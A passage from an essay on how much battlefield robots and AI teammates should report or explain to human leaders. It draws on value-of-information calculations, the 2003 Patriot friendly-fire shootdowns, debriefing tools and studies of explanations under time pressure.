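The 14% consists of real tripwires that the robot detects (90% of 5%, or 4.5%) and false alarms (10% of 95%, or 9.5%). Dividing 4.5 by 14 gives the 32%. About two alerts in three are false, but the leader should still halt for every one, because halting is better whenever the chance of a tripwire is above 10%.

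With the robot, the expected loss per stretch falls from 5 to 1.9. Halts account for 1.4 of this (14% of 10) and missed tripwires for the other 0.5 (0.5% of 100). The reduction of 3.1 is the robot's average value to the patrol over all stretches, including the many on which it finds nothing. A robot that has already detected something should instead use the value of that particular alert, which lowers the expected loss from 32 to 10. It should send the alert unless the interruption would cause a loss greater than 22.

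Here, a report of "nothing found" lowers the chance of a tripwire from 5% to 0.6%, but it has no value because the leader was going to walk on anyway. An alert can be worthless too. If the robot raised false alarms on half of all clear stretches, an alert would raise the chance of a tripwire to only about 9%, and the leader should ignore it.

The disruption caused by interrupting someone is harder to measure. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, a Microsoft Research paper that first appeared in 1999, estimated it for email alerts. Their software estimated what the user was probably doing, such as writing or sitting in a meeting, and averaged the disruption over those possibilities. It then compared the result with how much the user would lose by waiting until they next checked their messages. Likewise, if a patrol leader will look at the screen in a minute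 anyway, the robot should interrupt only for something that cannot wait a minute. Horvitz and colleagues also noted that several messages in one alert can disrupt the user less than several alerts.

In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), participants rated a robot that asked about their goals more distracting and less helpful than one that asked nothing, although the questions did not significantly reduce their task performance. Longer messages also take up more of a person's time. *Timing the Message* (Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues, 2025) allows about 0.3 seconds for each spoken word, so an 11-word warning to a driver takes over three seconds. A leader with several robots must divide their attention among them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) argues that whether one software agent should ask a person a question depends partly on what the other agents need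 from that person.

### When a reason is worth adding

The same arithmetic applies to reasons. Suppose the robot can also report which sensors triggered its alert. For real tripwires, 30% of alerts come from the camera alone and 70% from the camera and a laser scanner together. For false alarms, the shares are 60% and 40%. The chance of a tripwire is then 19% if the alert came from the camera alone and 45% if it came from both sensors. The leader knows more than before, but both figures are above 10%, so the leader halts either way and the reason has no value for this decision.

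With a better scanner, only 10% of real tripwires might produce an alert from the camera alone, with false alarms unchanged. A "camera only" alert would then mean a 7% chance of a tripwire, and the leader should walk on. Giving the reason now has value because it can reverse the leader's choice. But it cuts the expected loss per stretch only from 1.9 to about 1.7, a small gain compared with the 3.1 from the alerts themselves, and a few extra seconds of reading under pressure could easily cancel it.

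When the robot turns into the treeline, by contrast, the leader's choice depends on the reason, because the patrol should stop for a mine but not for a lost robot. The rule therefore requires the robot to send the reason. Both views support giving a reason in this case, which is the strongest argument for reasons. They differ on other cases, such as the display in the SAT model's experiments that explained every recommendation whether or not the explanation could change anyone's choice.

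The example also makes reasons look less useful than they are, because the leader has only two options. A real leader might go round to the left, go round to the right, call for engineers or follow the robot. A reason that does not affect whether to halt can still affect which of these to choose. Reasons also help with later decisions, which a rule that counts only the present decision leaves out. A leader who learns that three false alarms in a row came from sunlight on wet grass will treat the fourth alarm differently.

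In principle the calculation can include later decisions. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) derives an exact rule for when one member of a team should tell the others that they have reached a goal. The rule covers every possible sequence of future events, usually far too many for a robot to work through in the time available, so practical systems use simpler versions.

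### The rule in simulated teams

Milind Tambe built one of the first systems of this kind, described in his 1997 paper *Towards Flexible Teamwork*. It controlled teams of simulated attack and transport helicopters in military training exercises. A helicopter sent a message if p × M > C, where p is the chance that its teammates did not already know the fact, M is the penalty for their acting out of step with one another, and C is the penalty for sending the message. In good visibility, no helicopter announced that the team had reached a waypoint, because the others could see that and little depended on it. A helicopter that saw enemy tanks did report them, because although the others had probably seen them too, the penalty would be high if they had not.

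Tambe compared this selective team with one that always communicated and one that hardly ever did. The talkative team completed its attack missions but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The near-silent team got stuck on the way to its battle position because nobody sent a message that the others needed. It did complete one transport mission with only one or two messages, fewer than the selective team used. But when Tambe changed the scenario so that the transports arrived late at the meeting point, the near-silent team went wrong and the selective team coped.

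The selective team also sent more messages when conditions got worse. In poor visibility its pilots began to announce waypoints, because they could no longer assume the others had seen them. A fixed list of triggers would adapt in this way only if its author had anticipated poor visibility.

More recent work supports the rule with different kinds of machine. In *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams*, Rezazadeh, Chergui and colleagues (2026) simulated search-and-rescue teams that shared information over a weak radio link. Each member sent a message only if its value to the team exceeded the resources needed to deliver it. These teams met the same mission targets as teams that reported on carefully tuned schedules, and reduced use of the radio channel by a factor of 1.2 to 8.5. Message size also depended heavily on format, with a status report in English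 taking about 1,480 bits and a coded message giving a survivor's location taking 18.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, applied the rule to language models that had to decide whether to question a user before acting. The tasks included guessing an animal, where a correct answer earned 1 point, and diagnosing a disease, where it earned 10. A common alternative to the rule is to ask whenever confidence falls below a fixed level. This ignores the stakes, even though 80% confidence is more acceptable when guessing an animal than when diagnosing a disease. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

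These results show that the rule reduces the number of messages without harming the task, at least when someone has given it sensible values. In Tambe's system, human experts rated the penalties as low, medium or high. Dong and colleagues set a fixed penalty for each question. Neither had to work out how much an interruption harms a soldier under fire.

### What the robot doesn't know that its leader needs

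A trigger covers only what its author foresaw. In *Timely & Effective Decisions in Complex Environments*, Honorato and McConnell, two officers who have taught at the US Army's staff college, write that the events staffs list in advance as critical often never happen, while unlisted threats and opportunities do. Army doctrine uses the term "exceptional information" for facts that would have been on the list if anyone had thought of them. Joint Staff J7 likewise accepts that commanders at higher levels cannot predict every decision they will face, and quotes a former commander who saw the list as "more a philosophy of command and feedback" than a set of fixed requirements.

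A human scout who came across a group of children on the track would report them even if the order did not mention children. The order could also give the robot a general trigger, such as "report anything that might make me change the plan", which the value-of-information rule already requires. But the robot would then have to recognize what is exceptional, and in the second part of their article Honorato and McConnell warn that statistical systems and AI tend to smooth over outliers, which are sometimes the first sign that a situation has changed. They do not test this claim, and it may be less true of the newest models, but it is still a reason to include some deliberately crude triggers, such as an instruction to send a picture of anything on the track that the robot cannot classify.

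To judge whether a message could change the leader's decision, the robot also needs some idea of what the leader already knows. Hsu and colleagues, who study spoken warnings for drivers and pilots, divide the task into three parts: noticing from a person's behaviour that they lack some fact, working out which fact, and delivering it in time. In tests with simulated people, their assistant succeeded over 40% more often than methods that ignored the time people need to listen and react. A patrol leader's behaviour may reveal little. A leader walking steadily towards a tripwire has probably not seen it, but one who has halted might have done so for many reasons.

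In Rezazadeh and colleagues' simulation, teams kept most of their advantage even when their estimates of a message's value were typically wrong by a factor of seven. An elaborate model of what teammates believed worked no better than simpler estimates. Teams lost the advantage only in the search task, and only when the estimates ignored a message's content. So a robot may need only a rough idea of what matters. But the teammates in this simulation were also software, and a central station regularly told every sender what the team already knew. A robot gets no such broadcast of what a patrol leader knows.

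When in doubt, the robot should lean towards sending an alert. If it is 90% sure that the leader has already seen the tripwire, the alert is still worth a tenth of 22, or about 2. That probably outweighs the burden of one spoken word.

### Silence and the dead radio

A patrol leader whose robot is silent has to work out whether it has found nothing or its radio has failed. In one of the failures that led Tambe to write his system, a company of simulated helicopters sent a scout ahead and waited for its report. The scout crashed into a hillside, and the company waited indefinitely.

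A patrol that takes silence to mean "safe" runs a greater risk than that company, which took it to mean "not yet". On the track with a 5% chance of a tripwire, the mistake does no harm, because the leader should walk on even without a robot. Where the chance is 15%, the leader should halt unless the robot has searched the stretch and found nothing. Such a search lowers the chance to about 2%, so walking on has an expected loss of 2, compared with 10 for halting. But if the robot is silent because its radio is dead, the chance is still 15%, and walking on has an expected loss of 15.

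A report of "nothing found" had no value on the first track, but it is worth about 8 on the second. Under the rule, a robot should therefore report that it found nothing wherever a leader would need an all-clear before moving. A robot that stays silent unless a trigger is met follows the rule only if carrying on is the right choice without news.

The usual remedy is a scheduled check-in, a short message confirming that the robot is working and has found nothing. A missed check-in then prompts the leader to act. Headquarters already work this way. A sample list of serious incidents in Joint Staff J7's 2013 edition of *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* calls for an immediate report when a command post has lost communications for more than two hours.

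Two hours between check-ins is much too long for a patrol, because an all-clear has to arrive before the soldiers reach the ground it covers. A patrol moving at 3 km/h, 100 metres behind a robot, reaches the robot's current position in two minutes, so it makes more sense to tie check-ins to checkpoints than to the clock. Every transmission gives the enemy another chance to locate the sender, which is a reason to keep check-ins short and to hold anything that is not urgent for the next one.

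Check-ins also help when the robot's software is using a false position. An order to report straying more than five metres from the track may not catch this, because if the false position drifts gradually, the software keeps correcting the robot's course and never calculates that it has strayed that far. The value-of-information rule also misses the error, because the robot would assign zero value to reporting a fault it has not detected. But if the robot reports "on track" in its checkpoint 3 check-in and the leader can see it among the trees, the leader will know that something is wrong. This works only while the robot is in sight, so it would not help with a Gereon 10 km ahead of its platoon.

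## The view that understanding comes from training, testing and debriefing

The third view puts most of the effort into teaching soldiers about the robot before a patrol. Soldiers learn its habits in training, engineers measure its weaknesses in tests, and everyone reviews its reasons after the mission, when there is time to check them. During the mission, the robot sends little more than its status and what it has found. A leader can spot a fault behind an "on track" check-in only if they already know that the software can be wrong about the robot's position without detecting the error. The aim is to make soldiers familiar with the machine in much the way that shared drills make them familiar with one another.

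Explanations given during a mission compete with the task for attention, which is one reason to keep them out of it. Paleja and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, found that explanations during a task improved novices' awareness of the situation but took extra mental effort. Experts performed worse with them. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), people who heard spoken explanations from an AI partner in a game did no better in the end than people who heard none, but they improved 2.4 times as fast. The researchers call for more work to confirm this. If it is confirmed, the best time for a robot to explain itself may be during training, when soldiers can learn from the explanations and then do without them.

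The best-documented case for preparing people properly is the Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. Its software tracks and classifies objects on radar. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot was assigned to stop tactical ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

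At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the pilot had just begun to descend when the aircraft's flight profile met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile on their screen, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an electronic "friend or foe" challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew fired, and the missile instantly killed both airmen, whom The Register (2004) names as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

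The British inquiry found many contributory causes. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those that Iraq might use. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had no wider view of the airspace.

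The inquiry says the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds, and The Cove, an Australian Army website, says the aircraft was destroyed three minutes after it was classified. These figures may measure different intervals. The crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal, and had engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before.

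On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old US Navy pilot, as he flew his F/A-18 back from a mission near Karbala. UPI (2003) reported that he had listed avoiding Patriot missiles among his top concerns in his last email home.

There are two accounts of how this happened. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the official summary from US Central Command. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which recorded the jet's path as a missile track. A second battery then made the same mistake. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

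Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes a different chain of events. After the loss of the Tornado, units had begun keeping their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone had taken a second look. When a ballistic missile track appeared, the officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only meant to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The track was a false one caused by electromagnetic interference, and with no missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18.

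US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the invasion. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two (18%) were against friendly aircraft.

That figure is high mainly because there were so few enemies. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties over the same 30 days, so the two wrong engagements amount to about one per 20,500 sorties. A system can be right about nearly every friendly aircraft and still be wrong in almost a fifth of its engagements when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. An operator who understands this will look harder at a "hostile missile" symbol than one who has heard only that the system is accurate. Operators should learn this in training rather than in the last minute before impact.

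### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the home of Army air defence at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The question went to John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. The shootdowns did not surprise Hawley. He had warned of the dangers of automated air defence in a 1992 paper, and a specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong.

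Hawley traces the shootdowns to decisions made years before the war. Patriot's developers automated what they could and left the operators with whatever remained, without checking whether people could do it. Tests had revealed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but that information never reached operator training or tactics. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, its crews absorbed a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The Army also reduced crews' training and experience.

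The training that remained was largely what an Army board of inquiry called "rote drills". Crews became good at routines and took this as proof they were ready for combat. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

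Hawley's remedy is expertise, which he distinguishes from ordinary training. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he describes it as the ability to think critically about a developing situation, using deep technical and tactical knowledge. Reaching even a competent level takes several years of full-time work. Without expertise, he argues, the operator adds little, and a weapon supposedly under human supervision is in practice fully automatic.

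This is one expert's judgement, based on documents, interviews and observation. He put his warning in writing 11 years before the war, so his judgement is hard to dismiss as hindsight. The Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and it recommended more human control.

But Hawley has become less confident that training can solve the problem. In *Patriot Wars* he writes that people are very poor at watching an automated system for long periods and stepping in at the right moment, and that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for that job. The Army now teaches trainees to question Patriot's classifications, but similar mistakes still occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script. His team also successfully demonstrated a course designed to build expertise. Afterwards, units were able to get the extra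 training equipment, but the Army did little to change how it taught.

### Would a better report have changed the outcome?

If the Tornado's symbol had come with a reason, such as "speed and descent match an anti-radiation missile, no friend-or-foe reply," the crew would have learned almost nothing from it. They already knew about the missing reply, and the match was correct by the computer's own criteria, so the reason would have seemed to confirm that the aircraft was a missile.

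Other information might have helped. The message "Second identification mode not checked, no codes loaded" would have shown the crew that they had not tried every way of recognizing a friend. The British inquiry also thought that the crew would have been more likely to identify the Tornado as friendly if they had seen the wider air picture. But to act on that information, they would have had to go against their training and hold their fire while an apparent missile came at them. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado, because its flight path was about to change. If the crew had known how often early classifications changed, they would have had a reason to wait.

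A short message could have made much more difference in the second case, if Hawley's account is right. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. A warning such as "automatic mode: ready will fire" contains no reasoning, but it might have saved White's life. The Army later chose a more dependable fix, a setting called Weapon Safe, which prevents the system from engaging a track until an operator explicitly consents. This protects even a badly trained crew that has not read the screen.

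An explanation of the false track would have been less useful. If interference had created a track that looked like a ballistic missile, the software would have given that resemblance as its reason. According to Central Command, the operators were confident because two batteries agreed, so they needed to know whether both might be making the same mistake. The summary does not explain why the operators were fooled, so it is hard to say what message would have corrected them.

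The Patriot cases support the third view, but not completely. Better preparation would have helped in both cases, and a stated reason probably would not have helped in either. But a plain report of the system's mode or of a missing check might have helped a great deal.

### A manual for surprising aircraft

Hawley wanted operators to trust a machine less, but Major Greg Search, the first US Air Force pilot to operate a collaborative combat aircraft, worries that they will override it too often. Search (2026), in *A Rulebook for Surprises*, argues that autonomous aircraft do things that are "both correct and unexpected." Aircrews have traditionally treated any surprise as a malfunction. That makes sense with an autopilot that follows fixed rules, but much less with software the Air Force is buying to find solutions a pilot would not think of.

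His own experience shows why the old habit is hard to give up. On the first live flight to use the autonomy software in one of these aircraft, the software had to hold an altitude and a speed within a marked area of the map. It had to work out which way to turn to stay inside, and it made an inappropriate turn. Search stepped in and commanded a heading that the team had planned in advance, to reduce the risk of a mid-air collision. He had an expert on call, an agreed heading to fall back on and a simple task to judge the software against, none of which a fighter pilot would have in combat.

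Search proposes an "agent manual" that would apply to every aircraft using the same kind of software. The Air Force already has manuals for missions such as flight testing and medical evacuation, and these cover many types of aircraft. He prefers this to amending Directive 3000.09, which he thinks is the wrong place for such detail.

The manual would rate tasks by how hard they are for the software, which may be unrelated to how hard they are for a person. Software trained to support ground troops within a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a different mission than to the same mission in a differently shaped area. If one corner of a patrol area became unavailable, a human pilot would adjust the route without much thought, while the software might cut across the corner to cover more ground.

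It would also replace gut feeling with measured probabilities. Simulators could map how reliably the software performs each task, and the operator could compare the day's conditions with those in which the software had trained. The difficulty of a task should also depend on how much attention the operator can give it. A pilot flying at full speed to intercept an enemy may be able to give a command only once every five minutes, so a task that needs more frequent commands should count as harder.

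This is a sensible proposal, but measuring rare errors takes many trials. If testers see no failures in n independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that a dangerous error happens less than once in 1,000 trials, they need about 3,000 trials without one. To rule out an error as rare as Patriot's, at one in 20,500 sorties, they would need more than 60,000. Only a simulator could provide that many, and its results would hold only for the conditions somebody had thought to simulate. Search recognizes part of this problem, pointing out that sensor data may be worse in combat than in training, and that one bug in the latest software update could cause an error no matter how much training data the system had. Testers would therefore have to repeat at least some of the trials after every update.

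### Reading about a machine and practising with it

A manual also has to help the person reading it. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) tested this with 60 people, who each flew a simulated aircraft alongside another controlled by software. Each pair had to identify targets, then fly closer, into danger, to identify the targets' weapons. A third of the participants read a six-page document on how the software made decisions and what it was good at. Another third had a practice round with the software, and the rest had neither.

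Both kinds of preparation helped people discover sooner that it was a good tactic to send the sturdier uncrewed aircraft to do the dangerous work. Those who had read the document adopted this tactic fastest, but they also stuck to it. They took few risks themselves, which kept their scores steady but prevented them from getting the highest scores. People who had practised were more willing to let the software run on its own, though they understood less about how it worked. Average scores were nearly identical: 1,287 with the document, 1,295 with practice and 1,275 with neither.

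The study does not show that preparation improves results, at least in a game where people could learn over four rounds. It is more useful for deciding what to put in a manual. Participants valued knowing how the aircraft chose its targets and route, and where it was stronger or weaker than they were. Most found the formulas behind its decisions too complicated to use while playing. Eight of the 20 readers needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read, and a soldier may not get a second attempt. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured practice and free experimentation.

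### Debriefing a machine

After a mission, military crews go over what should have happened, what did happen, why, and what to change. A human wingman can answer questions in this debrief, but an uncrewed jet provides only data.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory is building a tool called ARCADE to answer pilots' questions in debriefs in place of the pilot that an uncrewed aircraft lacks. It takes in the mission plan and flight data, and pilots can then question it as they would another pilot. The laboratory delivered a prototype in early July 2026 to the Air Force unit at Nellis Air Force Base that experiments with collaborative combat aircraft. Jeff Groll, a former fighter pilot on the team, said that pilots could find the same answers in the raw data, but that a debrief may involve dozens of questions and the tool could save a lot of time. The program's leader, Andrew Heier, acknowledged that ARCADE,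 like other language models, is prone to bias and invented answers, and said that pilots will adopt it only if they trust it.

ARCADE grew out of the SMMAAL research project, whose leaders included Rohan Paleja, first author on the study in which live explanations made experts perform worse. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version for the video game Minecraft, in which a person and a software agent build a house together. Afterwards, the person can replay synchronized video from both points of view, with the agent's decisions marked on the timeline, and type questions to the language model GPT-4.

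The model works from a description of the mission and a log of events, not from the video, so its answers can be only as good as the log. One of the agents chose its actions with a decision tree, a branching set of rules, and the log recorded which branch it had taken at each event. If the agent kept chopping wood when the person already had plenty, the person could ask which phase of its rules it was in, and the log would contain the answer. A neural network's decisions do not pass through readable branches that a log could record, so a chat tool would have to infer the reason from what the machine did.

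Gu and colleagues had not yet tested whether their tool improved teamwork, but they proposed an experiment with three rounds of building, in which some people would use the tool between rounds. They also cite two earlier projects that used language models to explain robots' logs. Both had trouble with accuracy, and in one the explanations were easy to understand but not consistently correct. This is dangerous in a debrief, because a pilot who remembers a wrong reason will rely on it in the next mission.

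There is some evidence that structured reviews work. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) adapted the military after-action review for people assessing an AI system. Those who followed the procedure found more of the flaws in the system's reasoning and raised fewer false alarms than those who did not.

*Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (Dallas, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment closer to battlefield work, in which 66 people supervised two simulated ground robots, reviewed the session and then did it again. Performance improved by 24% in the group that watched a replay with coloured overlays showing the robots' state and the hazards, by 16% in the group that watched an ordinary screen recording, and by 20% in the group that only talked the session through with the experimenter.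 The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Every group had some form of review, so practice may explain some or all of the improvement. On this evidence, holding a debrief may matter more than the quality of its graphics.

### What an investigation needs

An investigation into a mistaken or unlawful strike needs far more information than a debrief does, and much more than a radio message can hold. If the Patriot crew had sent a perfect report after firing at the Tornado, it would have given the time, the place and the target, which the crew believed was an anti-radiation missile. The report would have been wrong about the most important fact, the identity of the target.

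The British inquiry worked out what had happened from the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, the state of the battery's equipment and witness statements from both sides. The table lists what such an inquiry has to establish about an automated weapon.

| Question | Records needed | What the Tornado inquiry found |
|---|---|---|
| What did the sensors detect? | Original sensor data, with times | An aircraft beginning its descent to base |
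| Why did the software classify it that way? | The software version, its criteria and the alternatives it rejected | Criteria that covered missiles from all over the world |
| Which checks took place? | Every query and reply, and the state of the equipment | No reply in one identification mode, and no codes for another |
| What did the crew know? | A recording of their screens, controls and voices | A symbol for a missile coming towards them |
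| What did others know? | Logs of radio and data links | A battery with only an indirect link to headquarters |

The third row is the hardest to cover with messages. If the crew had not noticed that they were missing a set of codes, they could not report it, and a machine that sends only what it has detected will never report that a check did not take place. People can find the gap afterwards in a continuous log.

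Investigators of a possibly unlawful strike must also establish what the people involved knew and intended. For that they need the orders, the limits set for the machine, and the exact time each piece of information reached the person who could have stopped the strike. All the clocks must agree, because it matters whether a warning appeared two seconds before launch or two seconds after. Investigators should also work from the log itself and use a tool like ARCADE only to navigate it, since language models can be wrong even about their own actions.

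Without such records, investigators may never learn what happened. The Defense Science Board often found too little data to identify the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents it studied. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on White's death, and its summary and Hawley's account still differ on whether anyone meant to fire.

Keeping the records is difficult. A loitering munition destroys its own memory when it hits the target, so it has to send its data beforehand, which takes radio time and may reveal the sender's position. A ground robot can store much more, but an enemy who captures it may be able to read the log.

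### Telling a clever surprise from a broken one

One objection to the third view is that nobody can train for a situation nobody has foreseen. Hawley himself notes that people have to step in during extreme situations, which are the hardest to reproduce in a simulator. A debrief comes too late for anyone the machine has already killed, and it can also teach the wrong lesson. On Hawley's account, units put their launchers on standby because of the Tornado incident, and ten days later that precaution contributed to White's death.

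Search's manual has the same problem. He writes that no current guidance teaches operators to judge whether a machine that surprises them is "smart or broken". From measured probabilities, operators could learn how often such a surprise is a fault, but not whether a particular one is.

The scout robot example shows the difference, again with invented numbers. Suppose tests have found that 90% of the robot's unexpected turns are sound and 10% are faults. A leader who knows only this will usually let the robot carry on, and will be wrong one time in ten. Now suppose the robot also states its aim, and reports "returning to track" in half of the faulty turns but only 1% of the sound ones. In 1,000 unexpected turns, the leader will get that message 59 times, 50 of them from a faulty robot. The message therefore raises the chance of a fault from 10% to about 85%, while any other stated aim lowers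 it to about 5%.

The message lets the leader tell one turn from another, which no amount of training could do. But the leader also needs the training, because a soldier who has never heard that a robot can lose its position might take "returning to track" as reassurance.

The share of unexpected turns caused by faults can change as conditions move away from those in the tests. If an enemy begins jamming in a way that the testers never tried, faults may cause half of all unexpected turns instead of a tenth, and the leader has no way of knowing that the share has changed. The figure in the manual then does harm, because it encourages the leader to trust the robot when a fault is more likely. The leader can still compare the robot's report with what is on the ground.

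## Whether explanations help when there are seconds to decide

A patrol leader can check a robot's message, such as "returning to track", against the ground only if there is time to hear it and look up. People who want robots to give reasons expect a reason to help even when there are only seconds to decide. Those who would send only what could change a decision expect a reason to help if it is short and relevant to the decision. Those who rely on training and debriefing expect it mostly to get in the way.

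### Two ways a reason can do harm

A leader listening to a robot cannot also listen to the soldier behind them, and may have only a few seconds to listen, look, decide and give an order. But an explanation does not have to add to the leader's mental workload. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people doing an optimisation task reported less mental demand and effort when they had explanations, whatever the format. Mental demand fell from about 65 to between 57 and 60 on a standard workload scale. Practice may account for some of the drop, since the same people worked with and without explanations. Still, an explanation can plausibly save effort when it replaces some of the thinking a person would otherwise have to do.

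The other danger is that a hurried person takes the presence of a reason as proof that the machine is right. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) links this kind of error to anchoring. People tend to start from the first answer they see and adjust it, which takes effort. When time is short, they stop adjusting early and end up close to that first answer.

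*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people followed an AI's predictions more often when it explained them, but much of the increase came when the predictions were wrong, and people's accuracy did not meaningfully change. The most heavily persuasive explanations also made people much slower. Slower decisions that are no more accurate would be especially bad for a patrol with only seconds to decide.

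Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), looked at how this happens. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants had no time limit and received advice from an AI that was wrong half the time. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's estimate.

In the researchers' statistical model, people who found the AI's reasoning clear were less likely to give up a right answer for its wrong one (an effect of −0.26). But they also tended to think the AI more competent and hold it more responsible for the result, and people with those views were more likely to follow wrong advice (+0.21 and +0.22). The three effects add up to a net increase of +0.17 in following wrong advice, the same as the overall effect on following correct advice. People who found the reasoning clearer therefore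 agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at judging when to agree.

These links are correlations between survey answers and behaviour, and people who already trusted the AI may have rated it as clearer. A patrol leader who is responsible for eight lives may also be slower to hand that responsibility to a machine than someone pricing used cars online.

### What a clock changes

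To measure the effect of time pressure, Swaroop and colleagues asked people to prescribe medicines for sick aliens. Participants saw each alien's symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. An AI recommended a medicine and gave an intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure, as a short reason. It picked the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

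In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. Half the conditions had a timer that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when time ran out, and the other half had none. Some people saw the AI's advice straight away, while others had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the advice. The table shows the average scores, with half marks for a second-best medicine.

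| Help | Accuracy, without and with a clock | Seconds per puzzle, without and with a clock | Share of flawed advice copied, without and with a clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66%, 51% | 86, 44 | |
| Advice first | 77%, 74% | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
| Own answer first, then advice | 79%, 76% | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |

The advice helped more under time pressure. Seeing it before answering raised accuracy by 11 points for people with plenty of time and by 23 points for people in a hurry. But hurried people also copied more of its mistakes. About 40 of every 100 recommendations were flawed, and people copied about 16 of those when they had plenty of time and 24 when they were in a hurry. Making hurried people answer before they saw the advice reduced this to about 18, but it added 14 seconds per puzzle and made no significant difference to their overall accuracy.

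Over-reliance was fairly stable in each person. Those who copied many of the AI's mistakes in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten. The half of participants less prone to over-reliance did better with the AI than either the AI alone or people without it. The other half did not.

The two groups also did better with different displays. On hard puzzles under time pressure, people prone to over-reliance scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The others scored about the same either way and were faster with the advice first. This part of the analysis was exploratory. If later studies confirm it, a unit could choose a display to suit each leader, but it would have to look for over-reliance during training, because personality questionnaires predicted it only weakly.

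In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues turned time pressure on or off every five minutes. They found no significant rise in copied mistakes under time pressure, probably because people who had worked under it kept hurrying after it was removed. If soldiers do the same, a unit that always practises at full speed may have trouble slowing down when it has time to think.

Without time pressure, people copied more mistakes when advice came with only some of the puzzles than when it came with all of them. If a robot seldom speaks, a leader may likewise give each message too much weight. The difference in the puzzle results disappeared under time pressure, when people were already relying on the advice too much.

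Everyone who got advice in these experiments also got a reason, so it is unclear from the results what the reason contributed. Haduong and Smith (2024) varied the reason in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, which people can do only slightly better than chance. Each person judged 24 reviews, answering first, then seeing an AI's verdict and deciding whether to change their mind. The verdict was wrong for half the reviews. One group saw only the verdict. A second group also saw coloured highlighting on the words that the AI associated with genuine or fake reviews. A third group also read a justification written by ChatGPT.

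Everyone worked under three kinds of pressure. For eight reviews, they earned a 50-cent bonus for each right answer. For another eight, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. For the remaining eight, they earned the bonus only if they answered within 30 seconds.

With no time limit, the written justifications made people better at accepting correct verdicts and resisting wrong ones. That gain disappeared under the time limit, though the evidence for this is only suggestive, because time pressure significantly affected accuracy in the researchers' analysis but not how well people accepted or resisted advice. ChatGPT, which wrote the justifications, was given no information about how the AI had reached its verdict and could have justified either answer, so even the gain without a time limit did not come from learning the AI's real reasons.

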